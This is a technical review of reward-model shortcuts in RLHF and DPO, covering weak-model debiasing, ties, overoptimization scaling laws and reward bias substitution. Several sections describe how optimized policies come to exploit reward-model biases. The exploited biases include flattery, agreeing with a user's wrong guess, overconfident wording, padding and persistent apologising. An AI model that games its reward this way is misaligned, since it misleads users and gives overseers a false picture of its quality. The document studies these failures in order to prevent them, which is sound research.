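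In principle, ties could work against unknown shortcuts, because people would only have to judge that two responses are equally good, without knowing which irrelevant features differ between them. According to a reply in the discussion of the online post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, ties also reduce the weight on any other spurious features that differ within the pairs, but they cannot correct errors in the judgments used to build them. If careful raters are also impressed by confident writing, they will call a confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one equally good, and training on that tie will teach the model to ignore correctness.

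The experiments do not test this possibility. Moya and colleagues chose the features themselves, then built ties by finding similar hotels with very different irrelevant features, by swapping those features, or by deleting the emojis. They describe constructing ties systematically as an open problem.

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a weak model on preference pairs, uses it to down-weight the easy ones, and then checks for a shortcut that nobody had targeted. Two methods from image classification are natural candidates: JTT (just train twice), which Qiu and colleagues tested on artificial data and images, and learning from failure, which trains a deliberately biased classifier alongside the main one to find the examples that should count more. The literature review in *Selective Tie Learning* covers length penalties, separate length outputs, changes to internal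 representations and added training pairs, but neither of these methods, for reward models or for DPO. The emoji data would suit such a test because a weak model could learn to count emojis without being told to. Accuracy after reversing the correlation would show how much the main model still relied on the shortcut.

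## Which reward model shortcuts a weak model can detect

A weak model can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut predicts the labels of the training pairs and is easier to learn than the task. Negation and word overlap met both conditions in natural language inference. Reward models favor a wider range of features, and it is less clear that all of these are easy to learn or that they come from the labels.

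### Five shortcuts in five reward models

*One Bias After Another* tests five reward models for shortcuts involving length, overconfidence, answer order, agreement with the user (sycophancy) and the writing style of particular language models. Four are recent, three with 8 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion. The fifth is an older and much less accurate model built on DeBERTa, a successor of BERT.

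The length test pairs an incorrect answer to a school math problem with a correct one of similar length, and then with a padded version of the correct answer that is almost three times as long. Padding raised the DeBERTa model's accuracy from 49.5% to 83.7%, which shows the familiar preference for long answers. It lowered the accuracy of the other four models by 7.5 to 25 percentage points because they overcorrect for length.

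The overconfidence test puts "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of an answer. Hedging correct answers this way lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. The answer-order test moves the correct option to different places in a list. The sycophancy test adds the user's guess to the prompt. On questions that the reward models otherwise got right, they preferred the user's wrong guess 24 to 63% of the time. The style test measures how much more probable a response is under one language model than under nine others, and correlates this with the score. The average correlations are only about 0.1, but they reach 0.37 for single language models.

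Two of the reward models, built on the 0.6-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, went through the same training pipeline. Comparing them is the closest available substitute for comparing a weak model with a main model.

| Measure | 0.6 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 69.8% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is padded | 11.8 points | 13.9 points |
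| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | 30.6 points | 23.1 points |
| Standard deviation of accuracy across answer positions, mean of four datasets | 9.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Preference for the user's wrong answer | 43.1% | 23.7% |
| Average correlation with model style | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The small model has all five shortcuts, and four are stronger than in the large model. Its accuracy is about 16 points lower, similar to the gap between TinyBERT and BERT. This is encouraging for the weak-model approach, but the small model trained on the full dataset and has clearly learned much of the task. It is also unclear from this comparison whether the shortcuts came from the preference labels or from Qwen3's pretraining.

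The paper sorts the five shortcuts by complexity. It classes length, overconfidence and answer order as low-complexity because removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activations largely corrects them, at least in some of the models. It classes sycophancy and style as high-complexity because this correction fails or has serious side effects. Linear classifiers trained on the activations give some independent support. They separated long from short answers with an AUC of 0.84 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the researchers removed the direction the classifiers had used, new ones reached only 0.51 to 0.77.

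This grouping describes how hard a shortcut is to remove from a finished reward model, which can differ from how hard it is for a small model to learn. For example, the sycophancy classifier had to separate agreement with a correct guess from agreement with an incorrect one, which requires knowing the answer, and its AUC was only 0.49 to 0.77. A model can follow the rule "prefer the response that agrees" without knowing the answer. In this test, the agreeing response repeats the answer the user suggested, so a model can find it by matching words between prompt and response. TinyBERT learned a rule of that kind in NLI. A small reward model that sees the prompt could therefore plausibly learn sycophancy if agreeing responses win often enough in the training pairs. A model that sees only the response could learn it only where the response contains open flattery, such as "You're absolutely right".

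Even if a weak model learned the rule, subtracting it would still not be safe. When the researchers removed the agreement direction from the Allen Institute for AI's reward model, its agreement with helpful guesses on math questions fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, while its agreement with harmful ones rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. A main model trained against a weak model that favors all agreement might also lose helpful agreement.

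Overconfidence seems to be the shortcut a weak model is most likely to detect, because hedging takes only a few words and those words are visible without the prompt. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the larger Qwen3 model almost always preferred the direct version of a correct answer, whether or not it had ranked the answers properly. Removing the hedging direction lowered this to 69.6% of the time when its ranking was right and 49.7% when it was wrong, so the remaining preference was a useful sign of whether the ranking was right. If a weak model learned only to penalize hedging in every case, subtracting its predictions could have a similar effect.

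A weak model can learn a length shortcut just as easily from responses alone, and the main danger is subtracting too much. It is less likely to detect answer order, even though that shortcut is simple. A response-only model could learn to favor answers that begin with "A", but preference datasets seldom contain multiple-choice questions, so the labels provide little training signal for this. A weak model can probably detect only part of a style preference. It could learn to favor stock phrases from a language model whose responses often won. But *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models favor text from their own base model, regardless of which preference data they trained on. A weak model cannot learn that preference from the labels, though one from the same model family might acquire it in pretraining.

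All these judgments about what a weak model could learn are inferences, because the measurements come from fully trained reward models and *One Bias After Another* did not train any weak ones.

### When reward models favor a feature more than people do

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with people more directly. They used GPT-4o to produce pairs of answers that differ mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. Three people and four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with the human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

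If this excess came from the training labels, a weak model trained on the same labels should show it too. The −0.12 can't show whether it did, because it comes from new judgments of rewritten answers. So Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference data, on which all four reward models had trained. When only one response was formatted as a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. For length, vagueness and agreement, the correlations with the training labels were close to those in the new human judgments. In those judgments, people preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time.

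A weak model would probably show the excess preference for lists and jargon, because the experiment records only which of two answers scores higher, not by how much. A model that has learned only that lists win 65.5% of the time would give them a margin of $\ln(0.655/0.345) \approx 0.64$ and so prefer the list in every pair that is otherwise equal. The reward models preferred the list version in 89.5% of pairs, so they need not have exaggerated the pattern in the labels. For jargon, a margin of 0.18 would be enough to produce the same one-sided result. Down-weighting would have little effect at such a small margin, because a pair in which the jargon-laden response won would get a weight of 0.46, compared with 0.5 for a pair that the weak model scores equally.

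The training labels do not explain the reward models' preference for length and vagueness in the same way. The preference may arise partly because these features overlap with others. The paper's example of a vague answer consists of short points under headings, so a model that had learned to prefer lists would probably favor it. A weak model could share a preference that arises this way. If the preference comes from pretraining, a weak model with a different base might not share it. Training a small model on the Skywork pairs and measuring its margins on the rewritten answers would help decide between these explanations, but Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only finished reward models.

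### Pairs that the weak model gets wrong

As in NLI, a pair that the weak model gets confidently wrong may be mislabeled rather than a counterexample to the shortcut. Preference labels can't be checked against a correct answer, and people often disagree with each other and even with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels, and all three agreed on 39.2% of the items.

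The human judgments in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* are also noisy. Agreement ranges from 71.9% for length to 85.7% for vagueness, but the lowest possible rate is 66.7%, because a two-to-one vote counts as two-thirds agreement. At 71.9%, all three people agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs. Random errors pull a correlation toward zero, so noise may explain some of the gap between −0.12 and +0.36, but not the difference in sign.

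Excluding a few careless annotators would probably not solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency varies gradually from person to person, with no separate group of bad annotators. Better instructions can help. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark with images as well as text, improved its instructions and thereby raised the share of comparisons on which annotators did not disagree from 63% to 75%.

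A short calculation shows how much these errors could matter. Suppose that each time people compare two responses, they report their real preference with probability $a$, independently of the last time. They then repeat their choice with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$. Setting this to 0.68 gives $a=0.8$, so one label in five is wrong. Now take 1,000 pairs with this error rate, a shortcut that points to the better response in 80% of them, and a weak model that always follows the shortcut. It contradicts the label in 320 pairs:

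| | Label correct | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut points to the better response | 640, weak model right | 160, weak model wrong |
| Shortcut points to the worse response | 160, weak model wrong | 40, weak model right |

Half of the apparent counterexamples, the pairs where the weak model disagrees with the label, are mislabeled. If the weak model assigns 90% to its choice on every pair, reweighting raises the mislabeled pairs' share of the total weight from 20% to 42%. If its confidence instead matches its 68% accuracy against the labels, their share rises only to 28%, which is another reason to calibrate the weak model.

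With unlimited data, random errors like these would shrink the preferences that the main model learns without reversing them. With limited data, a large reward model can memorize the errors. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that training on difficult preference examples, identified by high validation loss, lowered the win rate by 9.4% in experiments with four models. No weak model selected these examples, and difficult pairs aren't necessarily mislabeled, but the result is still evidence against emphasizing the hardest pairs.

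Label noise also makes the weak model's accuracy look closer to the main model's than it is. In the example, the weak model picks the truly better response 80% of the time, and a perfect main model always does. Measured against the noisy labels, they score 68% and 80%. Developers therefore need a carefully labeled test set to judge whether a weak model is weak enough. The noise may also partly explain why the two experts of Shen and colleagues had nearly equal accuracy.

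### Pairs that the weak model gets right

Down-weighting also affects pairs that are easy because one response is plainly better, such as when the other ignores the question. The labels on these pairs may be the most reliable. In the repeated comparisons of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had called one response much better preferred it again 73.9% of the time, against 58.6% for those who had called it slightly better, but that experiment had only 75 comparisons. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found a smaller difference when it used the judgments of some annotators in the HelpSteer3 dataset to predict those of another. Agreement was only 3.65 percentage points higher where the evidence of a strong preference was high than where it was low. Down-weighting easy pairs therefore shifts training toward less reliable labels, by an amount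 that probably depends on the dataset.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested in NLI whether a main model, BERT, takes shortcuts on the examples that are easy for a weak model, TinyBERT. They deleted one word at a time from examples that both models classified correctly and measured the change in each model's logit for the right label. The two models relied on clearly different words in 32% of the easy MNLI examples and close to half of the easy FEVER examples. In one contradiction example, TinyBERT depended mostly on "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis. They conclude that down-weighting every easy example wastes training data, although they acknowledge that BERT may sometimes have used a different shortcut. The same experiment would be easy to run on preference pairs, with margins in place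 of logits.

Preference data make it particularly hard to tell simple shortcuts from good qualities that are also simple. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted a linear model to 50 automatically described features of the responses in Anthropic's HH data. The two features with the largest positive weights were "includes educational content" (0.28) and "is structured with clear, distinct sections" (0.21). A weak model could learn both, even though the first sounds like a sign of quality and the second like a possible shortcut.

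Agreement among annotators doesn't show whether a feature is a shortcut or a genuine reason for preferring a response. Ng and colleagues prove that one can recover the intended preferences without identifying the shortcut, but they assume that different irrelevant features sway different annotators. If the same irrelevant feature sways everyone, it looks exactly like a genuine reason.

### Covering several shortcuts without a list

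Despite these problems, the method has an advantage over most of its competitors because it doesn't need anyone to label features. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, one such competitor, trains a second network to predict an attribute of a pair from the reward model's internal representation, and penalizes the reward model for making that prediction possible. This can remove nonlinear effects of length, formatting or sycophancy, but someone has to choose the attribute and record it for every pair.

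Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried correcting the reward models for named features. They fine-tuned the models on new training pairs in which the rejected response displays the unwanted feature. The share of pairs on which the models contradicted the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement was on jargon and vagueness. For lists and agreement, the share rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error.

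Correcting one feature at a time can also lead the policy to exploit another. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length, the policy wrote shorter answers but became overconfident. A weak model that had learned both length and confident wording would reduce the reward for both at once.

Some evidence suggests that preference data suit this approach. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find out what annotators prefer without specifying hypotheses in advance. These networks break a text's numerical representation into a few recognizable features. A small number of features accounted for most of the preference signal the researchers could predict across seven datasets. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, put the number at 5 to 10 per dataset. A small model could plausibly learn so few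 features without anyone listing them.

If a few simple features carry most of the signal, a weak model that learns them has learned most of what ordinary training would teach, so subtracting what it learned could also remove the reward model's ability to recognize real quality. Readable descriptions of the features would at least let a person review what the weak model has likely learned before subtracting it.

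### Planting a known shortcut

Developers could check whether a weak model isolates shortcuts by planting one whose effect they know. *RRM* (2024) planted a shortcut by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the beginning of 10% of the chosen responses. It then used reward models trained on these data to select the best of several answers, some of which also began with the phrase. Selection was more vulnerable to the phrase with an ordinary reward model than with RRM's own method. This design would not work for a weak model, however, because the phrase never appeared before a rejected response, and the main model needs such counterexamples.

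A suitable version would select 30% of the pairs at random and add the phrase to one response in each. That response would be the chosen one 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time, so the phrase would shift the log-odds of being chosen by $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. After training the weak model, the experimenters would add the phrase to one response in each untouched test pair and record the average change in the weak model's margin, $d$. With enough data, product of experts should leave the main model with a preference of $1.39-d$ for the phrase. If $d$ is 0.5, much of the shortcut remains, and if $d$ is 2.2, the main model penalizes the phrase by about 0.8.

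To isolate the phrase, the weak model must also learn little else, so it should be right in about 50% of test pairs without the phrase. If it is right in 65%, it has learned other things that people's choices depend on, and training will subtract those too. The experimenters could measure how much this harms the debiased model by comparing its accuracy on carefully labeled pairs with that of an ordinary reward model trained on the original data.

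They should also plant a difference that is easy to detect and reflects real quality. In another 10% of the pairs, for example, they could replace the rejected response with an answer to a different question. A weak model that sees the prompt may learn to recognize these replacements quickly. If the main model is worse at rejecting irrelevant answers than an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs, the method has removed a real signal of quality along with the shortcut.

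A fixed phrase is a favorable test case for the method. The phrase is inserted at random after the pairs are labeled, so given the label, it is independent of everything else in the pair. Length is not. Failure on a fixed phrase would therefore be strong evidence against the method, but success would not show how it handles shortcuts that usually accompany good answers.

Harder versions could replace the phrase with agreement with an opinion in the prompt, and then with vagueness, to find when the weak model no longer learns the shortcut before the task. Flipping a known share of the labels would measure how much noise hurts the method, and planting two shortcuts together would test whether it can handle several at once. The people who choose the weak model's size and training time should not know which shortcuts were planted, because tuning these settings on a known shortcut would not test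 whether the method works on unknown ones.

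## Why some shortcuts appear only when a policy is optimized

A weak model can easily learn a planted phrase that shifts a response's log-odds of being chosen by 1.39. Many features that a policy could exploit predict the training labels far less well, and some never differ between the two responses in a pair. A weak model is likely to fail to learn both kinds, but policy optimization can exploit any feature that raises the reward model's score.

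### Strong, faint and absent shortcuts

Length is a strong shortcut in RLCD, where the longer response won 63% of the time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which covers DPO and similar methods, reports that smaller models extrapolate more strongly from simple features such as length. This fits the idea that a weak model will pick up such shortcuts.

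Suppose a reward model has a faint shortcut: its score rises by 0.2 for each standard deviation of flattery, which has nothing to do with quality. If two responses differ only by one standard deviation of flattery, the more flattering one has a $\sigma(0.2)=0.55$ chance of being chosen. A weak model that has learned this exactly would give the pair a weight of 0.45 if the more flattering response was chosen and 0.55 if it was not, instead of 0.5 either way. Over random pairs, learning the shortcut lowers the average loss only from 0.693 to 0.683, less than a third of the gain from learning about length in RLCD, so brief training could easily miss it.

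The same 0.2 can transform a policy. Suppose flattery in the reference model's responses is normally distributed with mean zero and variance one, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.05. The optimal policy multiplies the density at flattery level $\phi$ by $e^{0.2\phi/0.05}=e^{4\phi}$, and completing the square gives

$$e^{-\phi^2/2}\,e^{4\phi} = e^{8}\,e^{-(\phi-4)^2/2}.$$

This is the same bell curve moved up by four standard deviations, so the policy's average response is more flattering than all but about one in 30,000 of the reference model's. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, and there is a limit to how flattering a response can be, but the shift comes from a preference that is hardly visible in the pairs.

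The amplification does not depend on the bell curve. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives an exact expression for the change in any feature $g$ of the responses to a prompt. With $\beta$ as the KL coefficient, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

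For a feature that a response either has or lacks, the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the reference model's responses that have it. A policy therefore cannot amplify a behavior that the reference model never shows, but it can amplify a rare one. If a stock phrase occurs in 1% of the reference model's responses and adds 0.2 to the score, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.05$ uses it in 36% of its own responses. But only about 2% of random pairs would have the phrase in exactly one response, so the weak model would have few examples to learn it from.

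Faint patterns can come from the annotators. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that independent errors average out over many labels, while a systematic shift in raters' preferences can persist, enter the reward model and change the odds between responses. Nobody has measured how large this effect is in real systems. There is more evidence for length. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight length imbalance in the preference data.

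In principle, weak-model debiasing can remove a faint shortcut too. If the weak model learns a flattery coefficient of exactly 0.2, product of experts subtracts it, even if the individual predictions are all close to one half. Small errors matter more here, because optimizing the policy divides any leftover coefficient by $\beta$. But if flattery were the only thing to learn, 2,000 random pairs would determine the coefficient to within about 0.03, which would leave a typical shift in flattery of 0.6 standard deviations instead of four. The harder problem is that a weak model that picks up every pattern that reduces the loss by 0.01 has probably also learned much of what makes a response good, and subtracting its predictions would remove that as well.

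Some shortcuts rely on features that both responses in every training pair have in equal amounts. Such a feature's contribution cancels in the margin, so the loss is the same whatever coefficient the reward model gives it. That coefficient depends on pretraining and on how the model generalizes from other features. The weak model also learns nothing about the feature from its labels, and if it comes from a different base model, its preference may be the opposite of the reward model's. Lamparth and colleagues cite research showing that reward models from different base model families can have similar RewardBench scores while systematically favoring different values.

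They also describe an audit of a Skywork reward model by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, who rewrote responses without changing their length. The reward model favored 10 of 17 tested features that a frontier language model judged undesirable. Among them were triple spaces between words and a fabricated quotation from a named official. Preference data probably contain few responses with triple spaces, so that preference is unlikely to come from the labels. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy caution that a policy won't necessarily learn to exploit every such bias.

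A feature can also have little effect on the original pairs and a large effect once the policy is optimized. In DPO experiments by Park and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues discuss, the reward implied by the policy correlated only weakly with length on the preference data, but substantially on the trained policy's own responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies, and a policy that apologized so persistently that training collapsed. We would first have to count how often apologetic responses won in the training pairs to find out whether a weak model could have caught this.

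### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a policy moves away from its reference model. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained other reward models on its preferences, and used the gold model again to score the resulting policies. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then declined. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the curve for reinforcement learning is

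$$R(d) = d\,(A - B\log d),$$

where $A$ and $B$ depend on the size of the reward model and of its dataset. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{A/B-1}$. The whole gain is gone at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* fits the same curve to DPO-style training, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not reduce the overoptimization and may have worsened it, so length was evidently not the only cause of the decline in win rate.

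As a policy is optimized, the quality of its responses can rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes an analysis in which quality can also improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The pattern depends on how the reward model's errors relate to the responses that optimization favors. The paper gives the example of a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount. Such a model still ranks responses perfectly, so selecting the highest-scoring one does no harm.

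A recent successor adds the amount of preference data to the picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation. It implies that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

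Their theoretical upper bound holds for any way of using the comparisons, so reweighting the same pairs cannot exceed it within their model. But that model treats the true rewards of different responses as independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about any others. Real reward models generalize across responses, which makes them useful but also allows them to learn shortcuts.

### Reward bias substitution

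These curves describe a policy exploiting a fixed reward. Lamparth and colleagues study what happens after developers edit the reward to remove a known bias. Training still favors a higher score, which the policy may now get from a different feature. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which correcting one bias shifts the optimization pressure onto correlated features.

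To make this precise, they describe responses by a list of features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$, such as length or confidence. A feature is spurious if, on the audit distribution, the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are known. They then regress the reward model's score on all the features together. The coefficient $g_i$ measures how much the score relies on feature $i$, and the basic correction subtracts that feature's contribution:

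$$M_i(r) = r - g_i\,\phi_i.$$

On the audit distribution, the correction sets the reliance on feature $i$ to zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, but the outcome depends on the policy. The researchers compare the optimal policies before and after the correction, using the same reference model and the same $\beta$, and classify the result by how average true reward and the other spurious features change.

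| Average true reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op (no visible effect) | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The class can also depend on the audit distribution used to estimate $g_i$, which is called audit-distribution sensitivity. In a simulation with a nonlinear reward, shifting the audit distribution's mean for the targeted feature by 1.5 standard deviations was alone enough to change the class from harmful substitution to contaminated success.

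Their main theorem is that no score computed on the audit distribution, including ranking accuracy and win rates, can distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the score has access to the true reward.

The proof is an example with three features, called length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality, the reward model adds up all three, and the correction removes length. Only the reference policy varies between cases. The audit distribution is fixed, so the audit scores are the same in every case. If the reference policy's features are normally distributed with variance one and correlation matrix $\Sigma$, optimizing a reward with coefficients $c$ moves their averages to $\Sigma c/\beta$. Removing length therefore changes average confidence by $-\Sigma_{12}/\beta$ and average quality by $-\Sigma_{13}/\beta$.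 The table shows the four cases for $\beta=0.5$.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | +1.0 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | Overcorrection |

The class names can be misleading. Confidence falls in the harmful case, which still counts as harmful because the definition includes any change in another spurious feature. The policy would become more confident only if length and confidence were negatively correlated.

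These results also depend on holding $\beta$ fixed, because removing length makes the reward smaller and keeps the policy closer to the reference model. If $\beta$ is adjusted so that every policy has a KL divergence of 4, the corrected reward gives an average quality of 2.0 in all four cases, while the original reward gives 1.0, 0.8, 1.5 and 2.1. In the third case, quality now rises, so the harmful substitution becomes a contaminated success. In the fourth, quality still falls slightly, but confidence rises from 1.4 to 2.0, so the overcorrection becomes a harmful substitution. The other two labels stay the same, and audit scores still cannot separate the corrections that improve quality from the one that reduces it.

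The proof requires the audit distribution to differ from the reference policy's response distribution. If the two are the same and $\beta$ is known, one can estimate the optimized policy's averages by weighting each audited response by $e^{r/\beta}$. Lamparth and colleagues warn that this estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely writes. In the flattery example, the weights are so uneven that about nine million reference responses would provide only as much information as one response from the optimized policy.

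Audit scores can still be useful on average despite an impossibility theorem. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on RewardBench predicted the resulting policies' quality fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.75 when the reward model selected the best of several responses and 0.61 under PPO. However, reward models with similar accuracy still led to substantially different policies.

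A second theorem shows that the audit data are sufficient to identify the outcome when combined with responses from the policies before and after the correction, their true rewards, and a list of the spurious features. The proof is short because the classes are defined by exactly these quantities. In practice, it is hard to measure the true reward and to know which features belong on the list.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

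To test whether substitution occurs in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The reward was the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model minus $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens. They did four 600-step training runs for each value of $\lambda$.

| Measure | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
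|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence as a sign of correctness | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy intact. But the policy answered fewer open questions correctly while expressing more confidence, and its confidence became a less reliable indicator of whether it was right. Before reinforcement learning, the model had a TriviaQA accuracy of 0.56 and an average confidence of 0.81. Training without a penalty left both about the same, so these changes came from the penalty rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

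Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to reduced hedging. Expressions of doubt take up words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to prefer confident answers anyway. This is plausible, but the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, and 15 of those came from lower accuracy. The accuracy at $\lambda=8$ is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52. Lamparth and colleagues did not test directly whether the reward relied more on confidence after the policy had changed, and they used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The experiment is clear evidence that a length penalty can have a harmful side effect, but weaker evidence that optimization pressure moved to confidence in particular.

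Correlated features do not always change together under optimization. In a separate analysis of 14,375 responses to people who described a conflict in which they were at fault, responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others. The GRPO runs showed no significant change in how often the policy abandoned an answer when the user objected, although this correlation might suggest that a length penalty would increase sycophancy.

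### Published corrections tested on a policy's responses

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two existing length corrections. One is the calibration by Huang and colleagues, which subtracts the average score at each length. The other comes from *One Bias After Another*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, and removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's activations. For each prompt, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 responses, and a reward model selected the one it scored highest.

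On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses. But best-of-64 selection only compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts this average rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the within-prompt correlations and the length-adjusted win rates against responses selected with the uncorrected reward.

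| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After removing the direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen3, 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
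| Skywork Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration made three Skywork models favor shorter responses and strengthened an existing preference for them in the Allen Institute's model. Two of the five win rates fell significantly below 50%. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, all five calibrated models instead favored longer responses, and accuracy with the Allen Institute's model dropped from 71.5% to 67.9%. Although the correction looked almost perfect across all responses, length still affected rewards among responses to the same prompt, and the direction of the effect changed between the two sets of prompts.

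Removing the direction worked better on AlpacaEval for every model except the Allen Institute's. Most of the differences in win rate are small, though, and neither test measured other features such as confidence. It is therefore unclear whether the losses come from overcorrection or substitution.

Finally, they surveyed 30 works on reducing bias in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to certify a successful mitigation. In five, the measured quality of the policy's responses fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the new tests above. Twelve reported better policies but did not track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality. None measured confidence in the policy's responses. For the other 25 methods, the survey shows that measurements are missing, not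 that the methods fail.

Shen and colleagues' product of experts is among the 12. They did not check whether its policy had become more confident or more sycophantic. Patterning is among the 13 because Wang and colleagues trained no policy.

### From one named feature to a weak model

The theorem about audit scores covers a correction that subtracts one named feature from a reward. Weak-model debiasing instead changes the training loss and may remove several features at once. Lamparth and colleagues discuss changes to the loss or the data in the context of DPO, where their method for classifying outcomes still applies because it only compares the two policies. They expect the limits of audit scores to carry over too, but do not prove it.

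For product of experts, most of this gap is easy to close. With unlimited data, a flexible main model learns the score behind people's choices minus the weak model's score. If the weak model has learned exactly the length term in the three-feature example, the main model's reward is confidence plus quality, the same corrected reward as in the proof. All four outcomes then follow, and no audit score can distinguish them. With limited data the subtraction is only approximate, but that is no reason to expect audits to be more informative.

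A weak model that captures several shortcuts could work better than a correction for one. If it learns length and confidence but nothing else, correcting for what it learned leaves only quality in the reward. At a KL divergence of 4, average quality is then 2.8 in all four cases, compared with 2.0 when only length is removed. Optimizing the policy may still change length or confidence if they are correlated with quality.

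This advantage shrinks if the weak model misses a shortcut. Suppose the reward is quality plus 0.5 times length plus 0.2 times flattery, where all three are independent with variance one, and the weak model removes only length. At the same $\beta$, the policy becomes exactly as flattering as before. If developers lower $\beta$ to use the same KL budget as before, quality and flattery both increase by 11%, because the part of the budget that was used for length now goes to both of them.

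A weak model is also less precise than the theorem's correction, which estimates the effect of length while holding quality fixed. As in the earlier example, correcting with a weak model that uses only length also removes the legitimate association between length and quality.

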